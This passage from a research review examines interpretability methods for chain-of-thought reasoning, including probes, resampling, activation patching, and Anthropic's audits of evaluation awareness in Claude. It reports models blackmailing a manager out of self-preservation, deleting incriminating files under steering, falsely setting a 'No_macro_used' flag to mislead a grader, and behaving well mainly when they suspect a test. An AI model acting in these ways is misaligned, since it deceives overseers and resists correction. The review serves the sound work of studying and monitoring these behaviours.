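For comparison, they trained a classifier on eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and how long the sentences are. It scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's advantage is statistically clear but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for crediting a probe with using information in the activations. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved detection by 0.03 to 0.04, so the probe isn't redundant. But the gap between the probe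 and the text classifier is much smaller here than the one Yuan and colleagues found after the first step with a simpler text classifier.

The probe was better at catching near misses than at catching the other failures. A wrong trace counts as missed in the table if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct.

| Failure type | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
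| Single-step failure | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The high miss rates partly reflect the cutoff. Since more than 80% of all 8B traces were correct, a well-calibrated probe gives most traces a score above 50%, and a stricter cutoff would catch more errors but raise more false alarms. The difference between the types is more informative. At 8B, a random single-step failure scored higher than a random near miss 76% of the time. After controls for trace length, answer position, difficulty and the best reachable value at step 0, the probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss single-step failures. At 4B the difference was only 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum the researchers had set for an effect worth counting.

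One possible explanation is that the probe detects uncertainty about the answer. In a near miss, the model could still reach either a right or a wrong answer at the end, while after a single-step failure it may continue with the wrong approach and show no further uncertainty. If so, a monitor based on such a probe would work worst where the model is consistently wrong.

A combined probe reversed the order. It read the same activations, but for wrong traces it learned to predict the rollout rate at each step instead of the final label. At 8B, it scored single-step failures above near misses only 40% of the time. The reversal is not very surprising, because near misses by definition still have a rollout rate above 0.1 at the last step tested, and single-step failures don't. The two probes also differed in their attention pattern, step weighting and training length, so the experiment can't isolate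 the effect of the labels. Still, the reversal means that the confidence probe's ranking can't be read as the model's own assessment of its failures.

The confidence probe hardly distinguished capability gaps from single-step failures, so Subhnil and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell them apart, using transcoder activations from one wrong trace per problem. At 8B it reached an AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.666 for the best baseline without activations. At 4B the scores were 0.667 and 0.618. The same classifier trained on ordinary activations did worse than the baseline at both sizes. Without a test on a random expansion of the same size, it is unclear whether the transcoders helped because of their learned features or just because they supplied 40 to 64 times as many inputs as the ordinary activations.

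### Finding the failing step

Single-step failures tend to happen late. In the median trace, recovery was lost 70% of the way through at 4B and 75% at 8B. A simple length rule can exploit this without reading anything the model wrote. For a trace with $L$ steps, it predicts

$$t=\mathrm{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big),$$

where the researchers fit the fraction $f$ on other problems. With $f=0.75$ and 21 steps, the rule always predicts step 15. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two steps of the failing step.

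They compared three kinds of probe with this rule. The pointer probe takes the whole finished trace as input and is trained directly on labelled failing steps. The value probe is trained to predict rollout rates, from which it calculates the failing step as in the example above. The final-label probe is trained only on whether the answer was correct, and picks the step where its estimate of success drops most. The table shows average results for the versions that use activations alone.

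| Probe | Model | Failing steps used for the test | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer | 4B | Main set | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Pointer | 4B | Separate reference set | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Value | 4B | Part of the reference set | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Final-label | 4B | Part of the reference set | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Value | 8B | Main set | 42.9% | 50.3% |

No single probe beat the length rule. The pointer probe did not beat it on the main set in any of ten training runs. On about a third of the traces, only one of the two was correct, so the probe had not simply learned the rule. Averaging five pointer probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 5.0. With a different weighting in training, the gain was 1.7 points and the interval included zero. The activations may therefore contain a little information about the failing step beyond the length of the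 trace, but too little to be very useful so far.

Rollouts can find the step more directly. The researchers simulated a search that checks every second step and then narrows down the interval in which recovery was lost. It came within two steps of the labelled step in 80.4% of cases. But the search used the same stored rollout rates that determined the labels, so this figure can't be compared with the probes' scores, and a search with fresh rollouts would probably agree with the labels less often. The search also takes a lot of compute. It checked an average of 6.6 points per trace, and with at least four rollouts at each point, diagnosing one wrong answer requires at least 26 extra continuations.

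### Why the final label doesn't determine the step

If steps are labeled by whether the final answer is correct, every step of a failed trace gets the same label, whether the reasoning went wrong at the first step or the last. A probe trained on these labels learns the average chance of success over all traces with similar activations up to that point. At best, if the activations contain everything relevant about the text so far, its output equals $V_t$, the chance that a new continuation succeeds.

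That still isn't the best reachable value, which depends on what happens later in the trace. Suppose two traces are identical up to step 3, where the rollout rate is 0.05. In one, the rate stays near zero, so the chance of recovery was lost at step 3 or earlier. In the other, the model identifies its mistake at step 4, the rate rises to 0.40, and a new error at step 6 ruins the trace. A probe that reads only the first three steps gets the same input in both cases, so it cannot give the right answer for both, however it is trained. Subhnil and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the text so far does not determine the best reachable value, but they did not measure how often that happens.

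This limit doesn't apply to the pointer probe, which takes the finished trace as input and is trained on the failing steps. In a finished trace, the true success probabilities at every step would determine the failing step exactly, but the value probe's estimates were too inaccurate to use this way. At 4B, its average error per step was 0.123, higher than the 0.104 from always predicting zero.

Noisy labels may be a larger problem. With only 4 to 16 rollouts at each point tested, chance can easily shift the apparent failing step. Of the 815 single-step failures in the reference set that were also in the main set, 84 were labeled with a different failure type there. Nobody knows how high even a perfect probe could score against such labels. Subhnil and colleagues consider this the main limitation, and the small gain from averaging several probes fits that view.

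They also found an error in how they had stored the activations. Each one came from a token up to 512 tokens before the intended one, and for about half of the traces, the activation for the final step belonged to an earlier step. They did not repeat the experiments with the positions corrected, so probes trained on the correct positions might do better. All the results come from mathematics and one model family, Qwen3.

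### Other definitions of the failing step

Many benchmarks instead label the first step that is itself incorrect. This can be a different step, because a model that writes "30 − 25 = 6" may correct itself in the next line and still reach the right answer. A valid step can also commit the model to an approach that it can't complete. Even the first mistake can be hard to identify, because *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that an inconsistency may become visible only several steps after the mistake that caused it.

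Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, trained a detector to locate the first wrong step in a reasoning trace from the sequence of activations across the trace. It located that step correctly in 92.9% of cases on PRM800K, a set of mathematics solutions with a label for each step, compared with 68.8% for a linear probe. On ProcessBench, a similar benchmark, the detector scored only 34.4%, which was above the linear probe's 24.4% but below the 46.3% of a baseline that used only the model's uncertainty about each token.

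The detector also transferred poorly between language models. When Alvarez and Baheri trained it on one model and tested it on another, its AUROC for wrong steps fell from about 0.94 to between 0.33 and 0.59. Another version transferred much better and reached 68.7% on ProcessBench, but it compares each step with the steps already labelled as correct, so it can't be used on a new trace.

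## Intervening on steps and states to see which matter

Probing can't show whether a step in the trace affected the answer, so researchers also change the step and check whether the answer changes. They can resample the step, delete or corrupt it, or copy its activations into another run. Steering with category vectors also intervenes on the model, but it pushes the model towards a kind of step and doesn't test any particular sentence.

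### Resampling from a sentence onward

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used rollouts to measure how much each sentence in a reasoning trace matters. For a sentence $S_i$, they sampled 100 continuations that keep the sentence and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. If the new sentence means the same as the old one, the comparison says little about whether the old one mattered. They therefore kept only the rollouts in which an embedding model rated the two as dissimilar, and compared the final answers:

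$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence in place, $A'$ is the final answer with a different sentence in its place, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model is right in 80% of rollouts with the original sentence and 40% with the replacement, and its wrong answers are all the same, the importance is about 0.38.

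The main results come from 20 traces by DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 14B model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten MATH problems. Sentences that state a plan or express uncertainty, including backtracking, had the highest importance. Sentences that calculate or recall facts had lower importance. Resampling with the distilled Llama 8B model gave a similar pattern.

Forced answering ranks calculations highest instead, and one of the ten problems shows why. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first arrived at 20 because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal. Accuracy over the rollouts rose sharply at that point, although the model did not reach the correct answer, 19, until sentence 41. Forced answers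 at sentence 13 were never correct because the model had only proposed the calculation.

This matters for the commitment boundary, which Scalena and colleagues located with forced answers, because the sentence that made the final answer likely may come much earlier than the boundary.

Ten problems is a small sample, and Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solves 25–75% of the time, where a single sentence can change the outcome most. The scores for calculations are also less reliable because the model usually produces the same calculation when it rewrites one, so few rollouts pass the filter.

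### Attention to earlier sentences

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in the attention heads by measuring, for each head, how much attention every sentence receives from later ones. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few sentences. These heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and little to calculations.

Receiver-head scores agree only weakly with resampling. A sentence's score had a correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, and self-checks had low importance for the answer despite the attention they get. Switching off 512 receiver heads, out of the model's 1,920 heads, cut accuracy from 64% to 28%, while switching off 512 other heads from the same layers cut it to 37%. With 256 heads switched off, the difference was only four percentage points. So receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than others,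 but the evidence comes from a model missing more than a quarter of its heads.

On the same traces, the most attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention from the top heads in the distilled model as in its base. Reasoning training may have sharpened the pattern, but the Llama pair showed no such difference.

Attention weights don't establish that one sentence influences another, so a third method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how the next-token probabilities change in each later sentence. In the binary-digits trace, this method linked the sentence expressing doubt about the answer 20 to a sentence 31 sentences later that reached 19 instead.

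Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed a similar method that deletes steps from the text and needs no access to the model's internals. Leaving out the prompt, they model the average log probability of the tokens in step $t$ as

$$F_t=\gamma_t+\sum_{\tau<t}\beta_{\tau,t}\,I_\tau,$$

where $I_\tau$ is 1 if step $\tau$ is present and 0 if they have deleted it. The fitted $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the influence of step $\tau$ on step $t$. They then deleted the steps with the highest scores and checked how much less likely the later step became. On grade-school mathematics, their scores beat the better version of the attention-blocking method by 3% to 19%, depending on the model. This test favours their method, because it uses the same deletions and log probabilities that the scores come from.

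### Why one trace is not enough

A reasoning model samples its text, so the same prompt can lead to many different traces. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that studying a single trace can't show what drives the model's decisions. In particular, when researchers remove a sentence, the model may make the same point later, which makes the removed sentence look unimportant.

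Their resilience score counts how many times they have to resample before a sentence's content stops coming back. A stricter importance measure then uses only rollouts in which nothing similar appears at any later point:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\ \text{for all}\ j\ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

They applied both measures to a test scenario from Anthropic, in which the model plays an email assistant that learns a manager is having an affair and is about to wipe it. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove, usually within one to four rounds, and their importance was close to zero (0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect.

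The result for plans is partly produced by the measure itself. A rollout in which the model never mentions threatening the manager is unlikely to end with a threat, regardless of why the idea didn't come up. Selecting rollouts by what happens later tends to make a sentence look more important, so the near-zero score for self-preservation is more informative than the result for plans.

Even so, the null result applies only to the self-preservation sentences. Removing them leaves in place the prompt's instruction to consider what the model's situation means for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. A concern for survival could also act through the activations without appearing in the text. Macar and colleagues call the result suggestive but say it doesn't settle whether self-preservation plays a role.

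In another experiment, they inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for instance by raising doubts or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other models or from other traces by the same model had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences resampled from the model itself at that point, and selected for the same meaning, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. An edit that doesn't fit the context can therefore make a step look unimportant. The contrast was weaker in mathematics, where the model ignored 9% of the handwritten sentences and 32% of the resampled ones.

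Macar and colleagues also studied hints like the professor's remark about answer B. They took 40 exam questions on which such a hint made DeepSeek's distilled 14B model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they picked a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, copied its first few sentences into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint biases many small choices along the way. One such choice may be whether to reconsider, since the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

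A gradual rise alone is weak evidence for this account, because any trace that ends in B should make B more likely as the model reads more of it, with or without a hint. Running the same test on traces that reached the wrong answer without a hint would show how much of the pattern comes from the hint. If the account is right, there may be no single dishonest sentence for a monitor to find.

In the last case, Qwen3-8B read résumés that differed only in the candidate's name and decided whether to offer an interview. Macar and colleagues resampled only once from each sentence but used 500 traces per version, and grouped similar sentences to estimate their average effect. Sentences noting that the decision was only about an interview raised the chance of a yes by up to 7.5 percentage points. Sentences that favoured a yes were slightly more common for names that suggested a Black woman than for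 names that suggested a white man (correlation 0.25). A bias of this kind is almost never stated as a reason in the text, but it can still show up in which considerations the model mentions.

### Moving token states into a direct answer

Resampling shows that a sentence matters, but not what the model's activations contribute. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used activation patching to test the activations' contribution on grade-school mathematics problems. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both instruction-tuned but without reasoning training, two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for only the final number. They copied the activation of one reasoning token into the last token of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

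| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy with a direct answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Problems that at least one patch solves | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row includes nearly all the problems that the model got wrong when it reasoned. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the activations often contain enough information to solve a problem even when the written reasoning fails.

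But a 150-token solution tested at 16 layers allows 2,400 patches, and only one has to succeed. As a control, they replaced the activations in about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% still gave the right answer. That is an average of about 135 random successes per problem, although they may be concentrated on easy problems. A fairer comparison for the 99.5% would be the share of problems that at least one random vector solves.

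The patches also probably don't carry a solution. Many of them made Llama write out its reasoning despite the instruction not to, and 62.5% of the full written solutions were correct. When the patched model wrote only a final answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, barely more than without a patch. One fixed location in the first quarter of the reasoning was enough to solve 80% of the problems if the model had room to write, close to its normal accuracy with reasoning. A simple explanation is that the patch switches the model from answering directly to reasoning in text, and the model then solves the problem through the new text.

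This would also explain why patches from early tokens worked better than those from late ones, and why patches from verbs (42% success in Llama) worked better than those from the numbers in a calculation (13%). Verbs may carry more of the signal to explain something in words. Late tokens do seem to contain some information about the answer, since 15.3% of the bare answers produced by patching them were correct.

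Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, patched individual SAE features instead of whole activations. They used Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, which are small, old models with no reasoning training. Their "chain of thought" was a prompt with three worked examples, and they took activations at layer 2 from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Moving 20 features from this prompt into a plain one raised the probability of the correct answer in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one.

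In the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between the prompts. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread over many features. But most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given token, so swapping 20 random ones should change little. The gain may come from replacing the activation with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. Chen and colleagues also trained a separate autoencoder for each prompt. If the swap mixed the two unrelated dictionaries, the chosen features would be no more meaningful than random ones. The study therefore provides little evidence about the written reasoning of current models.

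### Influence along the trace

If late steps had little influence, developers could cut them, and safety monitors could concentrate on the early ones. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by corrupting one step, for example changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and deleting everything after it. They measured the model's confidence as the margin $LD$ between its score for the correct answer and its highest score for any other, divided by the typical spread of its scores. Their metric is the percentage of this margin that the corruption removes:

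$$\mathrm{NLDD}=\frac{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|}\times 100.$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the score is −50, meaning the model became more confident in the right answer after the corruption. The "reasoning horizon" is the step, excluding the first, at which corruption has the largest average effect.

The experiments tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), deductions about invented categories (PrOntoQA) and matching nested brackets.

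| Model | Mean score, GSM8K | Mean score, PrOntoQA | Horizon, GSM8K (8 steps) | Horizon, brackets (12 steps) | Horizon, PrOntoQA (16 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 | 6 | 9 | 11 |

Ye and colleagues report a consistent horizon at 70–85% of the chain, after which steps have little or even harmful influence. But the positions in the table range from 63% to 100%, and for two models the horizon is the last PrOntoQA step, so no decay follows it. The horizon is also defined as the point where influence peaks, so influence is lower after it by definition.

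Truncation is another problem, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. A low score at step 7 may mean that the model doesn't use step 7, or that steps 1 to 6 were already enough to answer. GSM8K solutions also vary in length, and only the longer ones have a step 6, so the averages for early and late steps come from different sets of problems.

Gemma's negative score is the most surprising result, because the model answered 99% of the PrOntoQA questions correctly. Ye and colleagues take it as a sign that the model already has the answer and the reasoning interferes. But these questions have only two possible answers, and a corrupted step such as "No wumpus is a zumpus" could make the model more likely to answer "False" when that is correct.

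Wei and colleagues found that, in four reasoning models, a step's influence on later steps stayed roughly constant through the middle of the trace rather than steadily decaying. At the end, it fell on GSM8K but, for two of the models, rose on logic puzzles and exam questions. They measured influence on the following text, not on the answer, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Still, a general rule that late steps don't matter has little support.

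### Cost, plausibility and null results

The designs differ greatly in how much compute they need. Resampling 100 times from each of 144 sentences takes about 14,400 continuations, which the model has to generate token by token. Deleting each sentence once takes about 145 forward passes over existing text, and each pass processes all its tokens in parallel. However, the methods that need less compute depend on text or activations that the model would not have produced itself.

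| Design | Would the model write the edited trace? | What a null result may mean besides an unimportant step |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Yes | The model makes the same point later, or earlier text already determines the answer |
| Deleting a step or blocking attention to it | Often not, because later text refers to something missing | Other steps contain the same information |
| Corrupting a step and cutting the rest | Only partly, even with a check for fluency | The model ignores the error, or the earlier steps are enough |
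| Patching a token's activation | No, the activation comes from a different prompt | The information is spread over several tokens, or the new prompt prevents its use |

Effects are easier to interpret with resampling than with the other designs, where the model may partly be reacting to unusual input. To find out whether any of these scores measures faithfulness, researchers also need to test them on models whose real influences are already known.

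### Decodable steps without effect, and effects without a probe signal

In the hiring experiment, the model answered no 99% of the time after writing "Therefore, the answer is no", but writing that sentence hardly changed the outcome because the earlier text had already determined the decision. A probe on that sentence would predict the decision almost perfectly. A probe can also decode information from a step the model doesn't need, because another step repeats that information, or from a direction that later layers don't use.

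Ye and colleagues report a more extreme example from the bracket task, where a probe decoded the current nesting depth from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy, but the model answered none of the questions correctly. They conclude that the model represents the structure but fails to use it. However, every step states the depth in words, so the probe may only have detected what the model had just read. The depth also doesn't determine which type of bracket comes next. And since there are only a few types, a score of exactly zero suggests a problem with the answer format.

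A step can also matter when a probe finds nothing. Sentence 13 in the binary-digits problem changed the outcome by starting a calculation, before the model had computed the answer, 19. A probe for the final answer could therefore miss the sentence's importance, just as forced answering did. A probe trained to predict the chance of success might do better, but it could not predict whether the model would write the sentence. The activations just before sentence 13 are identical in all 100 rollouts, and random sampling determines whether the model converts to decimal or continues with the binary digits.

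Probes may also miss a hint that makes dozens of choices slightly more likely to favour B, because the effect at each sentence could be too small to detect even though the combined effect changes the answer. Macar and colleagues did not train probes on these traces. Training them at every sentence, with and without the hint, would test whether the activations reveal the bias before it has accumulated in the text.

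## What audits of frontier models have found behind the written reasoning

Evidence about the internal states of the strongest commercial models comes mainly from the companies that make them, and Anthropic has published a good deal of it. Its main finding concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that a situation is a test. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test will look safer in safety testing than it is. A reader of the chain of thought will notice this only if the model writes that the situation may be a test.

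### Comparing snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes what the company believes was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals. Anthropic trained one sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After checking that the autoencoder worked about as well on other snapshots, Anthropic ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same tests, averaged each feature's activation over all tokens, and ranked the features by how much their averages had increased.

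This design measures how strongly each snapshot uses a feature, which a crosscoder's decoder norms do not measure. But a dictionary learned from one snapshot may lack features for anything that appeared only later in training.

Honeypots are generated scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. On these tests, features for fake or artificial content were among the ten that increased most. The table gives each feature's rank, with a dash for those outside the top ten.

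| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

The same lists include features for colons in structured data and for sexual roleplay, so a high rank alone doesn't show that a feature matters. The honeypot result is the most informative because Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts, so they can't have been responding to a suspicion the model had already written down. But the honeypots closely resembled scenarios Anthropic had used in training, so the model may have learned to recognise this kind of text rather than tests in general.

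A second method compared the models' outputs. At each token, Anthropic took the model's scores for possible next tokens and pushed them further in the direction in which they had moved since an earlier model:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}}).$$

If a word's score rose from 2 in the earlier model to 3 in the later one, amplification with $\alpha$ set to 1 raises it to 4. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the earlier model and Sonnet 4.5 as the later one, amplification made remarks about being tested more common. In one scenario, the amplified model made such a remark when the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have an internal signal that it is being tested, usually too weak to affect what it writes, although amplification could also just exaggerate a tendency to write such remarks.

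### Inhibiting the representations of a test

To test whether these representations affect behaviour, Anthropic steered against 14 directions, one at a time, while the model worked through 100 honeypots. Ten were features from the sparse autoencoder. Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real scenario.

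Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 wrote more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never took the harmful action. Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common, and inhibiting some of them also led the model to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Ten random features had less effect on the remarks and never led to a harmful action. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

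In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When Anthropic inhibited a direction associated with being tested, the model deleted the files. This is the audit's most direct evidence that unwritten awareness of being tested influenced a decision, but it is a single example, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may instead have worked by damaging the model's reasoning. The random controls also don't fully rule out a general effect of disturbing the model, because Anthropic matched their length to the ten features but not to the four prompt differences.

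The effect varied a lot between tests. Inhibition raised harmful actions from zero to a few percent on research sabotage and had no effect on financial crimes. Anthropic also looked at 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier snapshot. Among those that didn't mention a test, the four features in the table predicted harmful actions only slightly better than chance. Awareness of being tested therefore seems to explain a small part of the model's good behaviour. Anthropic similarly concludes that it accounts for some, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models.

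### Asking a model about another model's activations

Someone has to interpret each feature of a sparse autoencoder, and a probe answers only the question it learned. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer arbitrary questions about activations in plain English. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation. At an early layer, the researchers add each activation $v_i$ to the placeholder's own activation $h_i$, after scaling it to the same length:

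$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

The oracle then writes its answer. It learned to do this from about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no classifications, and others involved predicting the words just before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with planted secrets, including twenty that hinted at a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For model diffing, the researchers gave the oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, and asked what was happening in the text. With the oracle's answers, an auditing agent could typically identify the topic of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial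 advice. The agent scored about 2 out of 5 on a scale where higher scores require noticing that something is wrong with the model. An existing diffing method that needed tuning for each model did equally well. The study didn't compare a reasoning model with its base model.

An oracle usually gives an answer even when it is guessing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may also answer correctly by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation. An oracle that did this with a chain of thought would add nothing to reading the trace. The secret words are a better test because they appear nowhere in the text.

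### Turning activations into text and back

An oracle's answer can also come from the question rather than the activation. For example, an oracle asked whether a model suspects it is being tested may answer "yes" because that is plausible, whatever the activation contains. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't use questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built them at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study.

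The first copy, the verbaliser, receives one activation in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it, called the explanation. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. With $h$ for the activation, $z$ for the explanation and $R$ for the reconstructor, training reduces the average error

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2.$$

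The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on the explanations it receives. The verbaliser learns by RL, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20–40% of the variance is missing from the reconstructions.

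A low reconstruction error doesn't require the explanations to be true or even readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This alone brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4. However, the verbaliser began by imitating another model's guesses, and some of its later claims may still be such guesses.

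To check whether the explanations became more informative with training, the researchers used five tests where they knew what an activation should contain. Accuracy improved, though on one classification test it rose only from 83% to 86%. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, so the two parts had probably not developed a private code. The explanations also mostly agreed with features from sparse autoencoders.

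An intervention gives better evidence that the explanations describe something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line in the system prompt that gave a reward for even numbers. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. In the explanation at the end of that line, they changed "reward" to "penalty". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector. The edit contained no odd or even numbers to copy, so the explanation must have captured something about the reward that affected the choice.

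### Suspicion that Claude did not write down

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 on 16 tests. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, generated an explanation for each token, and had a language model judge whether the explanation referred to a test. They counted a response as aware if at least one of its 50 explanations referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on ten of the tests. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

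Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for a general audience, reports that the NLA detected awareness of being tested in 16% of cases on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. Claude did not mention this awareness in any of the cases. The detection rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and less than 1% in ordinary claude.ai conversations whose users had agreed to share their data. Among 50 internal sessions with Anthropic's coding tool, the researchers found two that counted as aware, both conversations about designing tests.

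The difference between tests and ordinary use is large, but the percentages themselves mean little. If references to a test were scattered at random, 26% of responses would count as aware even if only 0.6% of the explanations contained one:

$$1-(1-0.006)^{50}\approx 0.26.$$

The measure can also miss awareness that the model states outright. In the blackmail scenario, it detected less awareness than the text showed, because few of the 50 tokens came from the short passage where Claude raised its suspicion. Even the explanations for tokens next to that passage didn't mention the suspicion.

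"Awareness" also overstates what some of the examples show. The study counts an explanation such as "Consistent with swebench task format" as aware, but a model could recognise a well-known benchmark's style without suspecting that anyone is testing its behaviour. This objection is weaker for the blackmail scenario, which one explanation described as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

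To check the measure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, and the NLA's rates moved in the expected direction. But they added the steering vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the explanations may just have described the added vector. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to make them more realistic, for example by turning a GPQA chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although some changes were too small to distinguish from noise. This is better evidence than the steering result, but if the NLA partly reconstructs the text, its explanations would also contain fewer signs of a test when the prompt looks less like an exam.

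A suspicion can stay out of the written reasoning because it doesn't require a long series of dependent steps. More complicated plans may have to be written down. In a test where Anthropic told Sonnet 4.5 to complete a harmful side task in secret, the model always revealed the task in its written reasoning.

During training, Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, had to complete a task without using macros, which are small automated scripts. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader, while the model's written output contained no such reasoning. Anyone who reads the script can see the false label, but the explanations suggest why the model added it. This is a single case, however, and the researchers have no independent record of the model's intention.

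### False statements in the explanations

NLA explanations often contain false statements. When the model read a couplet about a hungry rabbit, the explanations referred to lines that weren't in the prompt, including one about a white jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared claims about the input with the text and found that general themes were right more often than names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation could correctly identify the subject but name a source the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even though deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

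This check works only for claims about the text. A false claim about the model's reasoning, such as that it suspected a test, is much harder to catch because nobody can look up the answer. Anthropic therefore looks for repeated themes and tries to confirm them with other methods.

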